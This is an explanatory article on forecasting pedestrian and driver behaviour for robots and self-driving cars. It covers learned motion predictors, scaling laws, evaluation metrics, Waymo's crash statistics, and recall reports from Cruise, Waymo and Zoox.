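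Faster computing solves only part of this problem, because the beliefs can't be updated until the person moves. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate 8,192 copies of a person in parallel on a graphics processor. Each copy gets a destination and a value of θ drawn from the current beliefs. The software can produce 125 forecasts per second for one person, about 300 times as many as a plain version on an ordinary processor, which removes most of the computing delay.

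An engineer could instead keep some belief in θ = 0 at all times, so that the forecast always allows for a sudden turn. This widens every forecast, even for people who are walking predictably. *Comparison of Pedestrian Prediction Models from Trajectory and Appearance Data* (2023) argues for detecting changes in pedestrians' movement more accurately instead. Wider forecasts may do little harm when there is plenty of space. In simulations, *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) found that including uncertainty made a robot's route only slightly more conservative, though slower, and that forecasts of a single path were overconfident.

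The drawback was greater in a crowded room. Lu and colleagues had a wheeled robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 metre space among up to five people, who walked between goals without telling the robot which came next. The forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious, much like the merging cars that freeze when every gap looks unsafe. They then ruled out fast movement in the forecasts for anyone the camera detected as standing still.

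This freed some space, but the forecast now gives almost no probability to a standing person setting off quickly until the camera detects that she has started to move. The robot had some near misses with people, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour. They also saw people change their paths in response to the robot, which the model does not account for.

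## Waymo's learned predictors: forecasting from recorded driving

A robot can lower its confidence in a forecast only after someone has done something unexpected. Researchers at Waymo have tried to make such surprises rarer by training predictors on large amounts of recorded traffic, without specifying a reward, rationality coefficient or list of goals. In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) compared road users to people in a conversation, who keep responding to one another, and built a predictor that works much like a language model. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) then trained 84 models of this kind on a dataset of about 500,000 hours of driving to measure how much forecasts improve with more data and computing.

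### Turning movement into tokens

The predictor consists of two transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The first, the encoder, combines the shape of the road, represented as line segments, with the recent state of the traffic lights and the position, heading, speed and size of each tracked road user. Baniodeh and colleagues gave the encoder five seconds of history.

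These inputs leave out faces and gestures. The model represents a pedestrian looking at a phone as a box of a certain size moving at a certain speed, so her distraction can affect the forecast only if distracted people move differently.

The second transformer, the decoder, generates the predicted movement one step at a time. A language model picks words or word fragments, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary, and Seff and colleagues made a similar vocabulary for movement. Each token covers half a second and describes how a road user's displacement changes from the previous half-second. The change can take 13 values along each of two axes, which makes 169 tokens. If a car travelled 5 metres in the last half-second, the "no change" token moves it another 5 metres, while a braking token might move it only 4.

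The choice of vocabulary affects accuracy. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 169 tokens of this type with 2,048 typical movements taken from recordings. Over eight seconds, the average error was 3.2 metres with the small vocabulary and 3.5 metres with the large one. The small vocabulary's error fell to 3.1 metres when they defined its tokens relative to each road user's position and heading, so that the same manoeuvre always had the same token.

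During training, the model receives a recorded scene and everyone's true movements up to some moment, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that matches what the person did next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was 50% and 4.6 if p was 1%. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty, called the loss.

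### Forecasting everyone together

Many predictors forecast each road user separately. Suppose two drivers reach a merge at the same time, and each goes first half the time. In real traffic, one usually goes and the other waits. Separate forecasts can give the right odds for each driver, but combining them as if the drivers acted independently implies a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait.

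Seff and colleagues instead calculate the probability of everyone's movements together:

P(A₁, …, A_T | S) = Π_t Π_n P(a_t,n | A₁, …, A_t−1, S)

S is the scene, a_t,n is the token for road user n at step t, and A_t is the set of all tokens at that step. Each road user's token depends on all road users' tokens from earlier steps, but not on the others' tokens from the same step. Road users therefore react to each other with a half-second delay, which is reasonable because a driver generally needs at least that long to lift off the accelerator when the vehicle ahead brakes. Baniodeh and colleagues' models forecast eight road users for 11 seconds, which takes 176 tokens.

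The computer produces one possible future by randomly drawing a token for each road user, according to the model's probabilities, and feeding the tokens back into the model for the next step. Baniodeh and colleagues generated 64 futures per scene this way, then grouped each road user's paths into 12 representative ones, each with a probability.

An engineer can also fix one car's tokens and let the model fill in everyone else's. This lets the engineer predict what the driver behind will do if the car pulls out, which is the central question in the merging experiments. The prediction may be wrong because people tend to pull out in front of drivers who look willing to let them in, perhaps because of a glance or a wave that isn't in the model's data. The recordings therefore show drivers braking when someone pulls out, and the model may predict braking even from a driver who has no intention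 of giving way. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that recordings alone can't, in general, separate cause from correlation.

### What more data and computing bought

Baniodeh and colleagues' dataset contains 59.8 million 30-second clips, covering 5.6 million miles in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo's safety drivers were at the wheel throughout. The models have 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

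For each of seven computing budgets, the researchers trained models of different sizes and found the size with the lowest loss. A model that is too small can't represent the patterns in the data, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has processed enough examples. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63, where C is the amount of computing, and the best number of training examples grew in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the computing, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues summarise this as growing the model 1.5 times as fast as the data, which refers to the ratio of the exponents.

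The best models were about one-fiftieth the size of a language model trained with the same amount of computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most recorded driving consists of ordinary manoeuvres such as going straight, so a model needs a lot of data to learn the rarer ones. Small models are useful because they have to run quickly on a car's own computer.

With the best balance of size and data, the loss followed a power law plus a constant:

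L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing grows, but the loss never falls below L∞. If that constant reflects real unpredictability in how people move, more computing will not remove it. Baniodeh and colleagues think their limited data, overlapping training examples and sparse description of the scene are more likely explanations for it. The computing budgets span little more than a factor of a hundred, so extending the curve very far would be risky.

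Having enough data seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained models on Waymo's much smaller public dataset, with artificial variations added. Even with these additions, increasing the model from 5.3 million to 11.6 million parameters lowered the loss on the training data from 1.43 to 1.37, but the loss on scenes held back for testing rose from 1.48 to 1.49.

Baniodeh and colleagues also measured forecasts in metres. The standard score is the minimum average displacement error, or minADE:

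minADE = min over k of (1/T) × Σ_t distance(y_t,k, ŷ_t)

Here y_t,k is the position at time t in the k-th forecast, and ŷ_t is the person's actual position. The score is the average error of the closest forecast, and it improved as computing increased.

This is an open-loop test, because the forecasts don't affect what happens on the road. For a closed-loop test, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained the models to plan the automated car's own path along a given route, then let each one drive in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users moved as they had in a recording, and others were simulated and could react. The number of failed simulations also fell as computing increased.

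The test counts it as a failure if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did, for example by waiting where the human had gone. The published total combines these failures, so it shows that larger models drive more like people but not how much they reduce collisions. The test also scores the car's own plan, so it provides only indirect evidence about the car's forecasts of other people.

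### One scene in 100,000

A model with no theory of human error can still predict errors because the training penalty is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match how often people do each thing in the recordings. If seven in ten drivers race a particular yellow light, the best forecast is a 70% chance of racing, even if racing is the worse choice. The noisily rational model could never give the worse of two options more than a 50% chance.

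The same applies to biased, short-sighted and inattentive drivers, as long as the recordings contain enough of them and the inputs show when to expect them. But the model learns how often drivers do something, not why. If drivers race that light to beat a level crossing just beyond it, an inverse-planning model given that goal could predict the same behaviour at a new junction. A learned model would probably need examples from similar junctions.

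Rare errors are harder to capture by sampling. If one driver in 100,000 stops at a green light and reverses in a certain kind of scene, and the model has learned this probability exactly, the chance that none of 64 sampled futures includes it is 0.99999^64, or 99.94%. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities and for 1,024 samples, the most that Baniodeh and colleagues tried.

| True chance of the behaviour | Chance that 64 samples all miss it | Chance that 1,024 samples all miss it |
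|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 53% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 36% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.94% | 99.0% |

The middle row matters for the left turn across traffic, where the car's decision depended on whether the chance of racing was above or below about one in a thousand. Even if a rare path appears once among 64 samples, it may disappear when the software groups them into 12.

The omission barely changes the average score. If missing the reversing driver leaves the nearest forecast 10 metres off instead of 1 metre, the extra 9 metres adds only 0.09 millimetres to the average error over 100,000 scenes. The effect on training is also small. If the model treats the behaviour as ten times rarer than it is, its average penalty rises by only about 0.000014.

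A test set may not contain a rare behaviour at all. Researchers validate on a part of Waymo's public dataset that has roughly 43,000 scenes, so an event that occurs in one scene in 100,000 has about a 65% chance of never appearing there. A fleet would meet such an event regularly. In Baniodeh and colleagues' data, a 30-second clip covers a little under a tenth of a mile on average, so an event that occurs in one clip in 100,000 would occur about 100 times in every million miles.

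Drawing more samples would take a lot of computation, since about 300,000 are needed for a 95% chance of including the reversing driver. An engineer could instead choose a dangerous path and calculate its probability without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the path. But the model would still have few examples to learn from. If this behavior appears in one clip in 100,000, even Waymo's dataset would contain only about 600 cases, spread over many junctions and circumstances.

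### Why a better score may not mean better driving

A more basic fault of the minADE score is that it ignores probabilities. A predictor gets the same score whether it gave the true path a 90% chance or a 1% chance, as long as that path was among its guesses. That difference matters to a planner deciding whether to turn across traffic.

Baniodeh and colleagues also report a weighted error, which multiplies each path's error by its probability. This measure can reward overconfidence. Suppose 60% of drivers at a junction go straight and 40% turn, and the two paths are 10 metres apart on average. A forecast with exactly those probabilities has an average weighted error of 4.8 metres, while a forecast that everyone will go straight has an average of 4 metres. The training penalty doesn't have this problem, because it becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to something that then happens.

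Distance scores are also a poor measure of danger, so Siebinga and colleagues checked each modelled driver's manoeuvre before measuring its accuracy. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) criticises distance scores on similar grounds and also reports collision rates at each half-second.

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested whether better prediction scores lead to better driving. They note that less than 15 centimetres separates the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, and only 8 centimetres separates the top 20 on Waymo's. They connected three learned predictors to two planners and ran them in simulations based on recorded traffic. They also tested smaller versions of each predictor, a simple constant-speed forecast, and a perfect forecast that replayed what the other road users did.

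More accurate forecasts did not always produce better driving. In some cases a model with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well as or better than the full-sized one. One reason is that a benchmark scores a single forecast per scene, while a car makes a new one many times a second. If successive forecasts differ too much, the planner keeps changing the car's plan, even if each forecast is fairly accurate. Uber's software had an extreme form of this problem in Tempe.

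The other road users in these simulations followed their recordings and couldn't react to the car. This makes it easier to compare predictors, but if the car pulled out in front of someone, they would drive on regardless. Bouzidi and colleagues also selected scenes where the car's path crossed someone else's, since most recorded scenes are too easy to show a difference between predictors.

Research on planners supports the same conclusion. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared several systems' errors in matching recorded driving with their driving scores in simulation. The system with the smallest error (0.73) had the second-worst driving score (37.7), while the system with the best score (65.9) had an error of 0.92. The rank correlation between error and driving score was −0.36 (p = 0.43), where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving.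 Judging by the p-value, the comparison covered only about seven systems, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A score based on short simulations predicted driving performance much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

Baniodeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together. They point out that they changed only the scale, while earlier studies compared models with different designs and training objectives. Both findings are probably right. A better open-loop score is a good sign when an engineer enlarges one model, but it is a poor way to choose between different designs.

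### Removing cars that shouldn't matter

If a predictor has learned why people move as they do, deleting a parked car on the far side of a car park shouldn't change its forecast. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Waymo's public dataset. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that might influence the driver of the recording car. The researchers then deleted every road user that none of the five had marked, which left 13% of road users on average.

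They then used several learned predictors to forecast the recording car's path with and without the irrelevant road users. The error changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres in a typical scene, or 25% to 38% of the original error. It changed very little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres.

The 25% to 38% changes include forecasts that improved as well as forecasts that got worse. For one model, MultiPath++, forecasts improved in 43% of the scenes, so the average error rose only about 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. The models were more unstable than inaccurate, and the average error alone would not have shown this instability, just as it does not show rare behaviour.

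Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations. The models may have learned accidental patterns, such as a link between a full car park and a certain turn. They may also use other vehicles to locate the road, since some forecasts broke traffic rules once those vehicles were removed. A scene with most of its traffic removed is also unusual. When the researchers randomly deleted stationary road users during training, one model's original error fell from 0.90 to 0.82 metres, and the typical change fell from 0.23 to 0.18.

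Newer models are less sensitive but still affected. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two of them in *Super Agents and Confounders* and found changes of 12.7% and 17.0%. They also measured how much each surrounding road user helped or harmed a forecast, by adding road users in many different orders and averaging each one's effect. One model's average error was 1.05 metres with all surrounding road users included, 1.12 metres with none, and 0.96 metres with only the helpful ones.

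A car on the road couldn't achieve that last figure, because Jost and colleagues used what happened next to decide which road users were helpful to the forecast. But the figure suggests that including many of the surrounding road users made the forecast worse. When they trained the same model five times from different random starting points, which road users were helpful varied between the copies almost as much as it would by chance. An engineer who retrains a predictor may therefore get similar average accuracy from a model that fails in different scenes.

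Road layouts and local driving habits, among other things, differ between cities. Bouzidi and colleagues imitated a move to a new city by training their predictors on four datasets and testing them on a fifth, with 154,112 test cases. The datasets differ in sensors and labelling methods as well as location, so the test can't separate the effect of the city from the effects of the sensors and labelling.

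### Inside Waymo's current system

In 2025, Waymo described its production system in general terms. The company said it first trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. The system passes learned numerical summaries between its parts, but it also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which engineers can use to check its output.

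The same underlying model powers a simulator and a "critic", which searches recorded and simulated driving for poor decisions. When the critic finds one, Waymo generates a better alternative, trains the driving model on it, and tests the result in simulation. The company also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties. Waymo used to rely heavily on manual driving for training data, but it now has far more driverless miles than manual ones.

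In August 2026, Waymo argued for using a few large models instead of many specialised ones. It said that replaying recordings isn't enough for testing because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. It also said vision-language models are too slow to control the car in real time.

Waymo addresses the shortage of rare examples mainly through simulation. Waymo (2026) introduced a generative model that creates artificial camera and lidar data, and showed it continuing a real recording in which a vehicle drives the wrong way. Engineers can use such a model to simulate an event thousands of times, even if they have seen it only once or not at all. But they must either think of the event or rely on the simulator to produce it. A simulator trained on the same recordings as the predictor may leave out the same behaviour, and a critic based on the same model may fail to detect the omission.

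A similar concern applies to the validation layer, which Waymo says is independent and blocks paths that risk a collision. The risk of a collision depends on where other people are about to go. In the 2025 design, the component that forecasts other road users and plans the car's path also supplies signals to the validation layer, so a bad forecast could in principle affect both the plan and the check. Waymo's two accounts include no figures for the forecasts' accuracy or how often the validation layer steps in.

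### The fleet's crash record

Waymo publishes detailed crash figures, and they are very good. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares those miles with human driving in the same areas, using Waymo's safety data.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
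|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the 93 expected at the human rate. They had 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists. When Waymo announced these results in September 2026, it estimated that at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming one injured person per crash avoided.

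The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, and doesn't adjust for time of day. The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would presumably do better than the benchmark. In separate research on rare conflicts, Waymo compares its cars with a cognitive model of such a driver.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it takes the crashes from reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers, with 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in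 police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, although the sample there was small.

Waymo's newer figures show fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in all five areas, with reductions from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. This is encouraging evidence that the system works in different cities. But Waymo maps each city and validates its software there before carrying passengers, so the figures don't test how well an unchanged predictor would work in a new city.

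The crash figures also don't show how good the forecasts are. Waymo's cars have no drunk, tired or distracted driver, and their sensors cover every direction at once. They could have few crashes with mediocre forecasts if the planner leaves plenty of room, or with excellent forecasts and smaller margins. Forecasting seems most important at intersections, where crashes with other vehicles fell by 96%, but a car that never runs a red light would avoid many of those crashes without forecasting what anyone will do.

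Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%. A car has limited control over the driver behind it, and some of these crashes could result from a needless stop after a bad forecast. The totals count crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show whether any did.

Individual crashes may have nothing to do with prediction either. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from a period ending in mid-2025, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin, when a front wheel came off. A bad forecast also doesn't show up in the injury figures if nobody gets hurt. Even a forecasting error serious enough to cause a recall, such as Waymo's mistake about a towed truck, barely affects a rate calculated over hundreds of millions of miles.

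To measure how much prediction contributes, Waymo would have to change only the predictor, keep the sensors, planner and safety checks the same, and compare the results in the same simulated scenes, much as Bouzidi and colleagues did with public models.

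## The Cruise bus and Waymo tow-truck recalls: ordinary behaviour predicted wrongly

Recall reports sometimes show which crashes began with a bad forecast, which crash totals don't. In March 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, hit the back of a city bus in San Francisco. That December, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup truck a few minutes apart. Nobody was hurt, but both companies issued recalls and described the faults to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

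Cruise and Waymo each owned their whole fleet and had already updated the software by the time they filed their recall reports, so no cars went to a workshop.

### A bus that stopped in traffic

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car had detected both sections, but the rear one hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. The bus then slowed to a stop, and the car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*.

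Cruise's software recognised that the bus could bend, so it predicted that the rear section would follow the path of the front section. This rule is sensible while both sections are visible, but once the front was hidden, the software wrongly estimated that it was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. The car reacted to the front section's predicted movement even though the rear was in plain view and slowing down. Cruise's software relied on an old observation for too long, which is the opposite of the error in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded old observations too readily.

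The fault required an unusual sequence of events. According to the report Cruise filed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first had to detect both sections of the bus, the rear section then had to hide the front completely, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds. Although Cruise's cars encountered buses like this every day, the company found no other collision with the same cause.

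Cruise also pointed out that its fleet had driven more than a million driverless miles. That figure makes the fault seem rarer than it was, because it includes miles driven before the faulty code was released on 12 January 2023, only ten weeks before the crash.

Cruise updated every car by 25 March, two days after the collision, and then recalled the earlier software, which had been on 300 vehicles. Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". It did not explain how the new software handles a hidden front section.

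### A pickup that travelled at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards while improperly driving straight along the shared centre turn lane. The pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right, where a Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and neither Waymo car had passengers.

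The pickup stayed at a constant angle to the tow truck instead of lining up behind it. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), attributes this to a large steering angle on the pickup's rearmost axle. The pickup was facing backwards, so this was presumably its front axle, with the wheels left turned to one side.

An ordinary trailer straightens out behind the vehicle that pulls it. If φ is the angle between them, v is the speed and L is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's wheels, then on a straight road:

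dφ/dt = −(v/L) × sin φ

At 10 metres per second, with L = 4 metres, an angle of 20° shrinks to less than 2° within a second. But if the trailer's wheels are turned by 20°, the angle settles at 20°, and the wheels run about 1.4 metres to one side of the hitch. A predictor that treated the pickup as an ordinary trailer would predict that it would swing in behind the tow truck, out of the Waymo car's lane.

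Assuming that a vehicle moves in line with its body leads to a similar mistake. Many predictors use a "bicycle model", which reduces a vehicle to one front wheel and one rear wheel. With speed v and heading ψ, the version in *Implementation and evaluation of a prediction algorithm for an autonomous vehicle* (2025) gives its velocity along and across the road as:

dX/dt = v × cos ψ, dY/dt = v × sin ψ

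The model assumes that the rear wheels don't steer. For a pickup at 20° to the road, moving at 10 metres per second, it predicts 3.4 metres of sideways movement every second. The pickup's trailing end was on the right, so this movement would be to the left, again out of the Waymo car's lane. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) calls a simple model of this kind sufficient for "non-articulated vehicles performing normal driving maneuvers", and the towed pickup met neither condition.

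A better model needs the angle at the joint as a separate quantity, which can be difficult to measure. *Hybrid Machine Learning for Articulation Angle Estimation of Truck-Semitrailer Combinations* (2026) points out that some methods for estimating the angle of a lorry's own trailer start by assuming that it is zero while the lorry drives straight. That assumption would have been wrong in Phoenix from the start.

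Waymo has not published the forecast, so it is unclear which of these mistakes its software made. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the incorrect prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup. The company began updating its cars on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. In February it recalled the old software, which had been on 444 vehicles.

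### The wrong kind of object

The bus driver did nothing irrational. The tow-truck driver broke a rule by driving straight in a turn lane and didn't stop after either contact, but he held a steady course for several minutes. Someone who knew nothing about his goals could have watched how the towed pickup moved and predicted where it would be two seconds later.

The models of human error in the earlier experiments would therefore have been little help. A lower rationality coefficient θ would have spread the forecast around the wrong path. Even with a better estimate of what bus drivers want, Cruise's software would still have missed that the hidden front section had slowed down. Both predictors were misspecified because they made a false assumption about how the parts of an object move together, not about how people make decisions.

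An earlier Cruise crash did involve a driver who was breaking the rules. On 3 June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across traffic when an oncoming car approached at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that the driver would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the middle of its turn. The driver went straight on instead and hit the back of it. Cruise's recall report on the crash, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (NHTSA, 2022), covered 80 vehicles. A predictor that gave more weight to rule-breaking might have done better here, since the driver was already speeding.

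In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings lists both Cruise crashes among her examples of faulty software. She argues that automation has moved human error into the code rather than removing it from driving. The bus crash fits this description, because the only people who made a mistake were the ones who wrote and tested the software.

### Later recalls that name prediction

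Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" for a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), describes a car that edges out of a driveway towards the Zoox vehicle's lane and then stops. At more than 40 mph, the Zoox vehicle could predict too confidently that the other car would keep coming, plan its path on that basis, and be unable to avoid a crash when the car stopped. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

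Drivers often creep out of driveways and stop, so this was another failure to predict ordinary behaviour. Zoox's software may have correctly identified the kind of object it was tracking, but it assigned too little probability to one of two common actions. A wider forecast would probably have helped.

Prediction also played a part in a much larger recall in December 2025, after Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, it released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car set off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and reports 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

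Waymo doesn't say what the new method predicted about the buses. A false forecast that the bus was about to pull away would fit the description. The feature for priority vehicles had existed before without causing this behaviour, so the change to the predictor exposed a problem in how the planner used the forecasts. Waymo fixed this by stopping the planner from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped.

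It is doubtful whether Waymo's update solved the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, so they may not have involved prediction errors.

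### One mistake across a fleet

If one human driver in a hundred would misjudge the angled pickup and hit it, the chance that the next two drivers both hit it is about one in 10,000. Two Waymo cars' mistakes aren't independent in this way, because the cars run the same software. If one misreads the pickup, another that approaches in nearly the same way will probably misread it too.

The same thing has happened with errors that didn't involve prediction. Five Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, and seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

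Because its cars run identical software, a company can also correct them all at once, as Cruise did in two days. But the second Phoenix collision came within minutes of the first, and Waymo took nine days to begin its update. Until the software is fixed, a company has to restrict where or how its cars drive to prevent a repeat. Cruise disabled left turns across traffic after its 2022 crash. Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the Las Vegas collision, then resumed two days later, but only in areas where they would stay below 40 mph. For a fault as rare as the one in Phoenix, stopping a whole fleet may not be worth the disruption.

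A fleet-wide update can introduce a fault as quickly as it removes one, and routine software releases introduced both the bus error and the school-bus error. Updates also do not always work. By 29 June 2026, Waymo had installed the software for its construction-zone recall on every driverless car, but its cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Waymo issued an interim update on 6 November and that three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). By that time, California had barred them from its freeways.

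### Checking forecasts against what happened

A car can test its forecasts by comparing them with what it sees a moment later. Suppose the bus and the Cruise car were both moving at 8 metres per second, 10 metres apart, when the bus began to brake at 1.5 m/s². After t seconds, a constant-speed forecast would place the bus 0.75 × t² metres too far ahead, an error that would reach 1 metre after about 1.2 seconds. If the car kept its speed, it would hit the bus after about 3.7 seconds, so an alarm triggered by a 1-metre error would leave about 2.5 seconds to brake. The real speeds and distances may have been different, but the bus's rear section was visible throughout, so the car could have measured the error.

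The check has to use forecasts that are at least a second or so old. If the software makes a new forecast every tenth of a second from the bus's latest position and speed, and compares each one only with the next measurement, each error is less than a centimetre.

In Phoenix, the pickup stayed at an angle, so a forecast that it would leave the lane would have kept being wrong for as long as each car tracked it. The software could have lowered its confidence in that forecast, as in the walking experiments, and left room for the pickup to stay in the lane.

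The difficulty is choosing how much error should trigger an alarm, since even a good predictor is often wrong. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, add up the evidence over time. Their monitor keeps a score S, which it updates after each prediction error ε:

new S = max(0, S + ln(g(ε) / f(ε)))

f(ε) is the likelihood of an error ε when the predictor is working normally, and g(ε) is its likelihood when the predictor is failing. An error that is three times as likely under failure adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score. With an alarm threshold of 5, five such errors in a row would trigger the alarm. Errors are usually larger in dense city traffic than on a motorway, so the monitor adjusts its threshold to the current conditions.

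In one of the simulated settings closest to real driving, the monitor took an average of 11.2 steps to detect a failure, compared with 18.7 for a version that didn't adjust. It raised a false alarm about once every 2,200 steps. If a step is a tenth of a second, the monitor detects a failure in 1.1 seconds and raises a false alarm roughly every four minutes. If a step is half a second, as in nuScenes, detection takes 5.6 seconds, which is too slow for the bus example above. With so many false alarms, a taxi couldn't safely brake hard at every alarm, but it could perhaps increase its following distance. Guo and Su created the failures by altering recorded paths, so they didn't test the monitor on jointed vehicles like those in the recalls.

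The recall reports don't show whether any of the cars ran a check like this. NHTSA's form has a field for any warning that can occur before a defect causes harm. Cruise and Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in their 2023 and 2024 filings, and Zoox wrote "Not Applicable". The form was designed for defects that a driver might notice, so these entries don't show that the cars had no internal monitor. Cruise wrote that its engineers had studied whether this kind of error "might be identified sooner", but it didn't publish what they found.

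## The 2026 Santa Monica collision and the model of an attentive driver

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had just come out from between two stopped vehicles near an elementary school. In the recall cases, by contrast, the cars were already tracking the vehicles they hit. Waymo says that the Santa Monica car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Federal regulators are asking whether the car should have been more cautious before she appeared.

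### The crash on 24th Street

At about 8:30 that morning, the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school on Pearl Street. The empty car then turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report released on 3 March, reconstructs the next few seconds from the car's cameras and a school surveillance camera.

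Five vehicles were queuing in the southbound lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth, moved to its front, and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, because she had come from its left and had already crossed most of its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911.

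NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, differs from the NTSB's account on what hid the girl. It describes her running from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB's account is probably more reliable on this point because it draws on video. In both accounts, the car was passing a line of vehicles outside a school while parents were dropping off children.

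The accounts also disagree about her injuries. The Santa Monica police called the crash a "non-injury collision" in a statement quoted by WRGA News (2026), while both federal agencies recorded minor injuries. The police also said she crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

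The figure of under 6 mph comes from Waymo. The NTSB gives the car's speed before it braked but not its speed at impact.

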